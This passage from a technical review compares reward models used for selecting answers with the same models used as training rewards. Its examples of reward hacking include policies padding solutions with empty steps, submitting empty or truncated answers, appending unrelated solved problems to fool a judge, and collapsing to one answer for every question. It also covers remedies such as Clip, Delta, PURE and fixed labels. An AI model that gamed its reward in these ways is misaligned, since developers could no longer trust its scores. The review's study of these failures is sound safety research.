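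This works because A's tiny gaps are always correct. In a real reward model, a gap of 0.01 may be noise, and the division magnifies noise just as much. In an example from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1 and three scored 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 produce similar updates after the division. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that when seven of eight answers tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, the eighth gets the same push as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers per prompt, the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

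Whether the division helps seems to depend on how reliable the scores are. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on maths problems with checked answers, where a difference in score is always real, and showed that it acts as a separate step size for each prompt. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised training accuracy by up to about three percentage points on easier problems and seven on harder ones. It made no clear difference with a larger model that could already solve most of its training problems. But with a learned reward model, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) got better and more varied answers by leaving the division out, and in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, training without it improved faster and peaked higher.

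Razin and colleagues warn that when the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can swamp it, and scaling up all the scores enlarges both. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling didn't change the results. They suggest drawing more answers per prompt, or training the reward model to leave larger margins between good and bad answers. Fang and colleagues tested a majority-label reward model that failed in PPO, which suggests that larger margins carry their own risk.

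Combining scorers can reduce the variance too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that a weighted average of several rubric scores varies less than any one of them unless they are perfectly correlated. For example, the average of four equally weighted, uncorrelated scores with the same variance has a quarter of that variance. Averaging may still be worthwhile, because a second scorer can separate answers that the first scores equally.

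### Mediocre answers

Training can also be slow when the scores are accurate and well spread. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, analyses a policy that can give an excellent answer worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.8 or bad ones worth −1. The push that training gives an answer is its probability times the gap between its score and the average. If the excellent answer has a probability of 1% and the mediocre one 30%, the average score is −0.44 and the mediocre answer gets a push about 26 times as strong. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, so the variance in scores collapses and progress stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough.

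A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would avoid the delay, but it would make best-of-n much worse. With the correct scores, the answers returned by best-of-16 would have an average value of 0.82. With the mediocre answer scored at −1, best-of-16 would choose at random whenever the sample contained no excellent answer, and the average would fall to −0.24. Someone who chose between the two reward models by their best-of-n results would therefore reject the one that trains faster.

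Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to meet two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only that one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both. In other cases, the model learned both constraints with half credit but not without it.

They also used the theory to design a better accuracy measure. It ignores a ranking error if every answer that should have lost scores below the policy's average, since training will make those answers rarer anyway. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, the new measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

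Neither accuracy nor variance measures how easily a policy can exploit a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that this mattered more than RewardBench scores in its training runs. In those runs, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

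## Process supervision: scoring steps for selection and for reward

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and a reward model that judges only whole solutions may not detect this. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers. To get the reasoning right too, the researchers needed either step labels or a reward model whose outputs resembled them. With these methods, the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning fell to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

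They also used reward models in training, but only through expert iteration, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so the reward model still selected among samples.

The best-known case for PRMs comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label 800,000 steps in solutions to about 12,000 problems, then trained a PRM on the labels and tested it on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Given 1,860 solutions to each problem, the PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an ORM and 69.6% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues chose not to do any reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their result is only about selection.

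### Adding step scores to the reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of reward model in training in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (This is a different Gao from the one who led the work on over-optimisation.) They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, with PPO on maths problems. A program checked each final answer and gave a success reward of 5 if it was right. In some runs they added an ORM's score to this reward, and in others they added a PRM's step scores.

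With the success reward alone, accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding the ORM made no difference, but adding the PRM cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and later passes lowered it further.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the ORM was useless because it only estimates what the success reward already measures exactly. If that is right, the finding doesn't apply to tasks without an answer key, where there is no exact success reward.

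The PRM did harm because the policy learned to pad its answers. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9 although they contained no maths. It then added single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The answer received a total reward of 146.42, whereas a correct answer was worth 5.

The way the PRM got its labels may have encouraged the padding. A larger Qwen model generated eight completions from each step, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. An empty step easily meets this standard because it doesn't make a solvable problem unsolvable.

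### Why padding pays in training

To choose between solutions, developers usually score each one by the minimum of its step scores, their product or the last score, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards from all the steps.

Suppose a solution has five useful steps and the PRM gives each 0.95. The sum is 4.75 and the minimum is 0.95. Appending fifty empty steps that score 0.2 each raises the sum to 14.75 and lowers the minimum to 0.2. Best-of-n using the minimum would reject the padded solution, but PPO using the sum would reinforce it. With the success reward set at 5, every 25 empty steps add as much reward as a correct answer.

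The PRM in this example correctly gives the empty steps low scores, and it would work well for choosing between solutions. But if the training reward is the sum of the step scores, each empty step scored 0.2 adds 0.2 to the reward, and the policy can keep adding such steps until it reaches the length limit.

Subtracting the same amount from every step score would not affect selection by minimum, but it would change the summed reward. If the scores ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the policy would have a reason to write as few steps as possible. The previous section showed that the scale of the scores matters in training but not in selection, and with step rewards the same is true of the zero point.

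Averaging the scores gives the padded solution only 0.27, but it rewards padding with steps that the PRM scores highly. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last sentence of a correct solution often enough, the solution's average score rose above that of the original. A fixed penalty per step had the same weakness.

### Clip and Delta

They proposed two repairs that change the step scores before PPO adds them up. Write r(k) for the PRM's score of step k in a solution with K steps. The first repair, Clip, uses a threshold η:

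new score = min(r(k) − η, 0).

No step can now get a positive reward, and steps below the threshold get a negative one. With η = 0.9, each useful step in the example gets 0 and each empty step gets −0.7, so the padding lowers the total reward by 35 points.

The second repair, Delta, gives each step the difference between its score and the next one:

new score = r(k) − r(k+1).

Step K−1 keeps its own score and the last step gets 0, because the success reward already covers the ending. When PPO adds these up, everything in the middle cancels:

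(r(1) − r(2)) + (r(2) − r(3)) + … + (r(K−2) − r(K−1)) + r(K−1) = r(1).

The same cancellation happens from any later starting point, so the rewards from step k onwards add up to r(k). Each step gets credit for its own score, and nothing the policy writes afterwards can increase that credit.

The next table applies each rule to the two solutions above, and to a third answer that stops after its first useful step.

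| Rule | Five useful steps | With fifty empty steps added | First step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 14.75 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.77 | almost 0 | 0.95 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Clip (η = 0.9), summed | 0 | −35 | 0 |
| Delta, summed | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Every rule except the plain sum removes the reward for padding. But the unfinished answer scores as high as the full solution under the minimum, the last score and Clip, and higher under the product. Delta gives a single step no reward, but it would give an answer that stopped after two steps the full 0.95. With these rules, only the success reward gives the policy an incentive to finish.

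Both repairs stopped the collapse in Gao and colleagues' runs. In the results below, the first column gives accuracy when the model always picks the most likely next word, and the second gives accuracy when it samples its answers at random.

| Reward | Likeliest answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success + ORM | 30.6% | 27.1% |
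| Success + PRM, after one pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Success + PRM with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Success + PRM with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Success + PRM with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

They then repeated the comparison on five more Qwen models with up to seven billion parameters. With both repairs, the PRM raised sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points over the success reward alone for all six models. The accuracy of the models' most likely answers changed by less than a point in either direction. So the repaired PRM probably helps a little, and the repairs mostly undid the damage.

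The comparison is also incomplete. Gao and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that reward models like theirs are good at selection, and they report no best-of-n results for the ones they trained.

### Rewarding the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tests one process reward model (PRM) both as a selector and as a training reward. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single solution. But training models on the sum of its scores collapsed almost at once.

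Their remedy, called PURE, trains the policy on the minimum step score, which selection also uses. To avoid rewriting the training software, they multiply each step's score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step, so the weighted scores sum to roughly the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with roughly that minimum, and later steps receive roughly zero.

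In one training example, the model wrote three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, and then six steps of a solution that went wrong. Summing the rewards made the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely, which pushed the policy toward planning without solving the problem. Using the minimum instead made all nine steps less likely, and the probability of the first wrong step fell the most.

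Across three Qwen models, training on the minimum step score matched training on an answer key in about 30% of the training steps. The same PRM had failed when its scores were summed, so the rule for combining scores must explain the difference. Policies trained on the minimum still hacked the PRM, though. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by also using the answer key on 10% of the problems, and it averaged 53.3% on five maths tests.

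The automatic check against the answer key passed some long, very repetitive solutions, and training on them could ruin a policy within five updates.

### Rewarding progress

Another remedy changes what the PRM measures. In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argue that a step should earn the change it makes to the chance of success:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

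An empty step gets no reward because it doesn't change the chance of success. When the step rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, much as they do with Delta, leaving only the final chance minus the starting chance.

The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and Setlur and colleagues have a separate model, called the prover, finish it. A prover that is too strong succeeds after almost any step, and one that is too weak fails after almost any step, so neither can distinguish good steps from bad ones. A prover weaker than the policy can still help improve it.

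They trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict this progress, and compared them with ORMs in both roles. In test-time search, the verifiers gave more than 8% higher accuracy and needed a fifth to two thirds of the compute. In reinforcement learning, they gave more than 6% higher accuracy, and the policy needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. This is probably the strongest evidence that step scores can help in both roles. The training gain is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found with Clip and Delta, but the two gains are not directly comparable because Gao and colleagues measured theirs against an exact success reward.

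### DeepSeek's verdict

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but decided against them. They argue that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. They also argue that using a PRM in the training loop inevitably leads to reward hacking, so developers have to keep retraining it, which takes compute and complicates the rest of training.

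They add that PRMs are good at reranking answers and guiding search, but say that in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits were too small to justify the extra compute. They publish no measurements for this, so readers can't tell which PRMs they tried or whether they summed the scores. The first two reasons also apply to selection, where PRMs work anyway, so the case against using PRMs in training depends mostly on the third.

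### Answers that stop too early

Training on the minimum step score removes the reward for padding but favors short solutions. Suppose each step independently has a 5% chance of getting a low score. A ten-step solution then avoids low scores about 60% of the time and a one-step answer 95% of the time, so the policy can raise its reward just by writing fewer steps.

This happened in an experiment by Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026), which is also the closest thing to a controlled comparison of selection and training with PRMs. They trained two PRMs from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same solutions. For one, they used human step labels. For the other, they used no labels, only the probabilities that the Qwen model gave to the words for "correct" and "incorrect" after each step when it read a batch of solutions together.

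When choosing among eight answers on three maths benchmarks, the supervised process reward model and the unsupervised one performed about equally well, averaging 60.0% and 60.1%. Gadetsky and colleagues then used each model as the reward in PURE, with the same settings.

| Policy | Supervised PRM as reward | Unsupervised PRM as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 updates | Finished all 532 updates |
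| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred | Finished all 532 updates |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed at about update 30 | Collapsed at about update 100 |

Policies trained on the supervised PRM ended up giving answers that were empty or a few characters long, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, the one policy that collapsed wrote a single sensible opening sentence and stopped. For example, it would explain that an absolute-value equation splits into two cases and list them, but not solve them. Such openings scored up to 0.99.

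A score of 0.65 for an empty answer would rarely affect selection. Suppose a model's solutions to a hard problem score 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half. The best of eight will score 0.9 more than 99% of the time, so an empty answer will almost never be selected, even if the model writes one. But the solutions average only 0.5. When the same scores are used as reward, a policy that can't tell in advance which attempts will go well gets a higher average reward by submitting an empty answer.

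This tie doesn't show that selection results are worthless, because the test was not very sensitive. It also covered eight other PRMs, and it couldn't separate any of the ten, which all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%.

To find out why the unsupervised PRM was harder to hack, Gadetsky and colleagues used the ordinary supervised method to train a third PRM on labels that the unsupervised one had produced. Instead of giving empty answers, the policy now wrote its whole solution as one long step, which is still hacking but much less harmful. The weakness of the original supervised PRM therefore seems to come from the human labels, or from how a PRM generalises from them, and not from the training method. Nobody has yet explained what about the labels causes it.

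Using the answer key on 10% of the problems, as Cheng and colleagues recommend, didn't reliably help. With the supervised PRM and the smallest policy, the collapse came sooner with the answer key than without it.

The successful runs are evidence against DeepSeek's claim that PRMs "inevitably" lead to reward hacking. Training with the unsupervised PRM raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on the three benchmarks to 47.3%, compared with 43.2% for training on the answer key. But 532 updates is a short run, and the third policy shows that this PRM can be hacked too.

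### Appended problems and extra steps

Some PRMs are language models that write out their judgments. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained several of these without human labels or an answer key. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority vote on each step became its label. The paper then uses a PRM's final judgment of the whole solution as the reward for training a seven-billion-parameter policy.

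At first, when the policy failed to solve the given problem, it added an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution. The PRM scored the added problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on the maths tests dropped to almost zero. A verifier that gave only a final verdict, without judging steps, also failed, but not until about update 400. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to any solution with more than one final answer or with text after the final answer.

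Other failures appeared when they put the step judgements into the reward:

- **Extra steps.** One reward gave 60% of its weight to the final verdict and 40% to the share of steps judged correct. The policy began splitting simple arithmetic into many small steps. A problem that took it 19 steps early in training took 39 later on.
- **A single step.** Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution earned 0.1, while a solution written as one step earned 1, so the policy put everything into one step.

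The reward gained from extra steps can be tiny. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds about 0.01 to the reward. But these runs used GRPO, whose division step magnifies even a gap that small when all 16 solutions get the same verdict.

With the format rule in place and the final verdict as the only reward, the policy's average on six maths benchmarks rose from 34.5% before reinforcement learning to 43.9% after training on the answer key, or 47.4% after training on a PRM that explains its reasoning for each step. That PRM had more to draw on than an answer key because it was twice the size of the policy and had learned from an even larger model. It could also mark down a correct answer reached by luck, which an answer key would accept.

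A second PRM, which judged steps without giving explanations, scored higher on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step (67.5 against 65.7), but it trained the weaker policy, at 44.1%. Malik and colleagues likewise found that reward models that judged more accurately did not necessarily train better policies.

In a sense, the 47.4% is a result for outcome supervision, because the PRM checks the steps to reach its verdict but the policy gets only one score per solution. Rahman and colleagues did find that step judgements helped when used to cancel the penalty on correct steps in failed solutions and the reward for wrong steps in successful ones. On three of the benchmarks, this method beat using the final verdict alone by about three points. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to longer and longer solutions.

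### Training that beats selection

Outside maths, a PRM has helped far more as a reward than as a selector. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method, AgentPRM, uses thousands of the model's own games to train a PRM to estimate the chance of completing the task after a given action.

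The starting model completed 87 of the 134 test games. When the PRM picked the best of 16 possible actions at every turn, it completed 91. After training on the same PRM, it completed 99 without any help, and 113 when the PRM also picked its actions. After two more rounds, each with a new PRM trained on fresh games, the model completed 118 without help.

Choudhury's training compares two actions at the same point in a game and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. It never adds the scores up, and each score already covers the rest of the game, so padding a game with extra actions does not increase the reward.

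Over-optimisation was still a problem. In one run, success fell from 82% to 70% after 400 updates while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy started to exploit one of them. All their scores rose together, so disagreement between them could not be used to decide when to stop training.

Choudhury also trained a PRM from demonstrations alone, using 10,000 examples from an expert agent that completed 91% of the games. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour. The PRM learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the model's own using the difference between successive scores. Selection with this PRM raised success from 64.9% to only 69.0%, while one round of training raised it to 82.8%. Fine-tuning directly on the demonstrations gave 63.4%.

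The two PRMs looked about equally good at selection (67.9% and 69.0%), but the policies trained on them finished nine points apart. If all 16 actions the starting model proposes are bad, even the best PRM can't help in selection, whereas training can move the model towards actions it used to propose very rarely.

### Rewards learned from worked solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to maths, medical and general science questions. Their reward model learns to separate good solutions from bad ones. They trained versions that score every token (a word or part of a word), every fifteenth token, or only the end of a solution.

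Selection worked nearly everywhere. Picking the best of 16 answers by the learned reward beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. In training, the reward that scored only the end did best in seven of nine cases, and the denser ones were often worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where fine-tuning reached 70.1%:

| What the reward scores | Accuracy after training | With best-of-16 added | Gain from selection |
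|---|---|---|---|
| The end only | 85.8% | 88.8% | 3.0 |
| Every fifteenth token | 78.8% | 82.5% | 3.7 |
| Every token | 38.4% | 55.7% | 17.4 |

The rewards in this experiment are averages, so the policy couldn't increase its reward through length alone. Fanconi and colleagues blame noise, arguing that a reward model that judges every token makes many small mistakes, which training amplifies. The same scores were still useful for finding errors. When the researchers inserted a mistake into a correct solution, the scores dropped most sharply within seven tokens of it 55% of the time, compared with about 31% by chance.

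The end-only reward succeeds partly because it indirectly uses an answer key. Fanconi and colleagues count one of the policy's own solutions as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert. Without this check, a smaller model's accuracy was 31% instead of 56%. For Qwen2.5-7B, training directly on the correct answers did better than the end-only reward, reaching 89.0%.

Ranking the three rewards in the table by their gain from selection reverses their order in the training results. But each gain was measured on the policy trained with that reward, and a badly damaged policy has the most room for improvement. A fairer test would use all three rewards to select among the same model's answers. Fanconi and colleagues ran such a test only for rewards that score every fifteenth token, and those improved the results in all 18 combinations of model and task.

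## Majority vote: from choosing an answer to rewarding agreement

At test time, majority voting improves results substantially with little effort. It added 15 percentage points in Cheng and colleagues' tests on MATH. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) reached 74.2% on GSM8K by voting with PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without showing it any human-written worked examples. As a training signal, the vote often works as well as an answer key for the first few hundred updates, but in many longer runs it has then taught the model to give every question the same answer.

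### From a vote to a reward

To train on votes, a developer has the model answer a question several times, takes the most frequent final answer as the label, and rewards every solution that agrees with it:

reward = 1 if the solution gives the majority answer, 0 if it doesn't.

The policy gradient then treats the label as if it came from an answer key.

In the earlier example, nine of 16 solutions gave the right answer, 67, and five gave 83. The label is therefore 67, and the average reward is 9/16, or about 0.56. Each solution that gave 67 gets a push of 0.44 and each of the others gets −0.56, as with an answer key. If nine solutions had given 83 and five had given 67, the pushes would be the same size, but training would make the five correct solutions less likely.

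### One question at a time

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analysed the effect of repeated updates in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*. If each update reached the KL-penalised optimum, with the penalty measured from the current model, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). A real gradient update moves in the same direction but goes only part of the way.

The table shows how the probability of the right answer changes when β = 1. In the middle column, the right answer starts at 50% and the most likely wrong answer at 30%. In the last column, these starting probabilities are swapped.

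| Updates | Right answer starts ahead | Right answer starts behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% |
| 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 3 | 95% | 3% |

A vote among enough samples would also get the first question right and the second one wrong. But after a wrong vote at test time, about ten of the 32 samples still contain the right answer, and a good reward model could find it. After three training updates, only one sample in 35 contains it, and after ten, one in 37,000. Training on a wrong vote therefore leaves every other selection method with few or no right answers to choose from.

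He and colleagues prove that the policy converges on the initial majority answer, provided that this answer keeps winning the vote and its probability keeps rising. With few samples, the first condition can fail because the wrong answer can win early votes by chance, and training can then lock it in. In the limit, the model gives only the majority answer, and the different solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions. The trained model would then be exactly as accurate as a very large vote among the original model's samples, so the only benefit of training would be that voting is no longer needed.

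Real results have landed on both sides of that prediction, because training on one question also changes the answers to others.

### Training on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, uses the vote reward to train a model on the questions it will be tested on, without using their answers. Despite the name, it changes the model's weights. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues report in *TTRL* (2025) that the trained model can beat the original model's majority vote and comes close to a model trained on the correct answers.

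Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and found smaller effects. They compared votes among 32 samples before and after training. The improvement was noticeable but limited, and it was larger on larger test sets. For nearly every one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a maths competition, the trained model gave the same answer on every attempt, and its accuracy stayed high. This is close to what the one-question analysis predicts.

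Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, ran TTRL on Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with training on the correct answers to the same test questions:

| Test | Before training | Vote as reward | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column overstates the benefit of training on the answer key, because a model trained on the answers to 30 test questions can memorise them. The pattern across the rows is still informative. The vote achieved about two thirds of the answer key's gain on MATH-500, where the model was already right more often than not, but only about a quarter on AIME. On AIME, agreement among the samples rose much faster with the vote than with the answer key. It reached its ceiling after about 125 updates, about when accuracy levelled off.

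A trained model can beat the original vote only if training on some questions improves its answers to others. In an extreme example of this, He et al. chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained it on the votes. The votes on those problems stayed wrong, but accuracy on two separate competition tests went up.

### The same answer to every question

Shafayat and colleagues also used votes for ordinary training and called this self-rewarded training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of maths problems, with 16 problems per update and 32 solutions to each, and tested it on other competition problems. With all three training sets, accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. With two of them, the peak matched that of a model trained on the correct answers.

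The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems and is harder. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in the run trained with the answer key, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the answer-key run kept improving. The vote reward and the KL divergence both jumped when accuracy collapsed. After 1,200 updates, the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the number 1.

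At 16 problems per update, the peak came after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, or about 37% to 55% of one pass through the set. The model had trained on almost no problem twice, so it can't have collapsed by settling on wrong answers to particular problems. It must have learned something that also raised agreement on new problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar collapse outside maths. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using the majority vote among 16 solutions as the reward. The model improved at first, got worse after about 500 updates, and by update 846 answered 0 to every question. In one solution, it correctly worked out that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The vote counts only final answers, so the correct reasoning didn't affect the reward.

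A model can maximize this reward by giving the same answer to every problem. If it always answers 1, it earns the full reward each time, whereas ordinary attempts earn 0.5 on average on a problem where half the solutions agree. The KL penalty in Shafayat and colleagues' runs was too weak to prevent this. They set β to 0.001, which, by the odds formula given earlier, lets a rewarded answer's odds grow by a factor of exp(1,000).

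How the collapse starts is less obvious. The exploits in earlier sections got a high score the first time a model produced them, but a lone answer of 1 among 32 solutions gets no reward. It must first win a vote, which is easiest on a problem the model can't solve. If the answers scatter widely, a common default such as 0 or 1 might win with three votes out of 32. The average reward is then 0.09, and each of the three winners gets a push of 0.91, about twice what the correct solutions got in the example with nine votes out of 16. These pushes can add up across hard problems because they favour the same default, while the right answers differ from problem to problem. This account is a guess, but it fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that the harder set collapsed sooner.

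Testing the vote on the original model would not have revealed any of this. Voting works at test time because wrong attempts tend to produce different answers, which makes agreement evidence of correctness, but rewarding agreement during training gradually makes it useless as evidence.

### Labels that stay fixed

To test whether the changing labels were the cause, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every DAPO problem, stored the winning answers, and used them as the labels for reinforcement learning. Training was much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with live votes. With stored labels, answering 1 to everything earns a reward only on the few problems where the original model's vote was 1.

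An experiment with deliberately wrong labels supports the same explanation. Rahman and colleagues replaced some of the correct answers in their training sets with the model's own most frequent wrong answer and kept those labels fixed during training. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science when its labels came from votes updated during training. A model can evidently learn a good deal from wrong labels if training doesn't change them.

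Fine-tuning on voted answers, which keeps the labels fixed, came before the reinforcement learning version. Huang and colleagues sampled many solutions to each question, kept those whose answer won the vote, and fine-tuned PaLM-540B on them. *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve through Interactive Demonstrations* (2023) reports two more details of this recipe. It used a high sampling temperature to make the solutions more varied, and it added copies of the training examples in other formats, such as the final answer alone. Training on questions the model wrote itself, starting from ten real ones, also improved its reasoning, though less than training on real questions did. *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes a later variant that pairs the most popular answer with the least popular one and trains on the pairs with DPO.

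Training a model to imitate the voted solutions can do as much harm on any single question as reinforcement learning. After one round, a model that imitated them perfectly would give only the majority answer, right or wrong. But every training example is the original model's attempt at that question, and the original model doesn't answer 1 to everything, so the data contains no such habit to imitate.

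This method also has a good record partly because most of this work stopped after one or a few rounds. If each round's model voted on the labels for the next round, many short rounds would amount to live voting, and the protection would presumably wear off. A teacher model that changes slowly during reinforcement learning would fall between a frozen teacher and live voting. Shafayat and colleagues tested only a frozen teacher, so their result makes a slowly changing one look promising but doesn't show how slowly it would have to change.

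### Fewer and easier problems

Adding fresh training problems appears to make collapse more likely. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates with majority votes as the reward, using between 32 and 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the vote reward kept rising while its agreement with the answer key fell. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds and found the same pattern.

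With 32 problems, the model's sampled answers to each one soon agree. Every solution then gets the same reward, so learning stops. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, so training continues to reinforce any habit that produces agreement. This would explain why TTRL, which usually trains on small test sets, has a better record than vote training on large ones.

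Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO for three passes without a collapse, and accuracy reached about the level of a model trained on the correct answers to the full set. They could pick the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities. The vote reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. They warn that longer training might still end in collapse.

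Clear evidence supports early stopping, but it requires correct answers for some problems. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and tracked accuracy on them during training. It peaked at nearly the same point in training as accuracy on the other tests, so a developer could have stopped there and lost very little accuracy. Without any answer key, the developer would see only that the reward was rising.

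Adjusting the training settings mainly delays the collapse. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Their most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

### Checking the vote

Several methods keep live votes but try to make agreement alone less likely to earn a reward. A vote reduces all the samples to one label, so a 17–15 result and a unanimous one count as equally certain. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this basic weakness. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting the winning answer only when the majority is strong, and also marking some answers as wrong. If weak votes on unsolvable problems start a collapse, this should remove many of those votes, but it offers no protection once every sample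 gives the answer 1.

Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions on which the samples contain very few different answers. When they combined this with votes weighted by the model's confidence, the average over the three tests in the table above rose modestly, from 51.6% to 53.3%. But the lower weight also slows learning on questions where the samples agree because they are right.

Another approach rewards a solution for how it reaches its answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in correct solutions the model tends to favour the final answer from early on, while in incorrect ones it switches between several. After each step, the method checks which of the sampled answers the model gives the highest probability, and it rewards solutions where this is the solution's own final answer from early on. The solution to the sucrose problem that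 reached 68.4 grams and then answered 0 would probably score badly. In the paper's tests, training on this reward brought Llama3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% on a MATH test, against 51.8% with an answer key. But the reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so a policy could in principle learn to favour 0 from the first line.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the candidate answers before the vote, so a wrong but popular answer can lose. This is the only one of these remedies that uses evidence from outside the model, and it works only where a tool can check something relevant.

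### Which models can learn from votes

The same vote reward helps some models much more than others. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on votes, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had already been trained on a lot of extra maths text, made lasting gains. Llama models got worse on maths as their vote reward rose.

They then tried to fix Llama3.2-3B with extra training before reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning allowed it to improve from majority-vote rewards, but fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems without the reasoning did not. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of maths text increased the gains, but only when combined with the reasoning examples.

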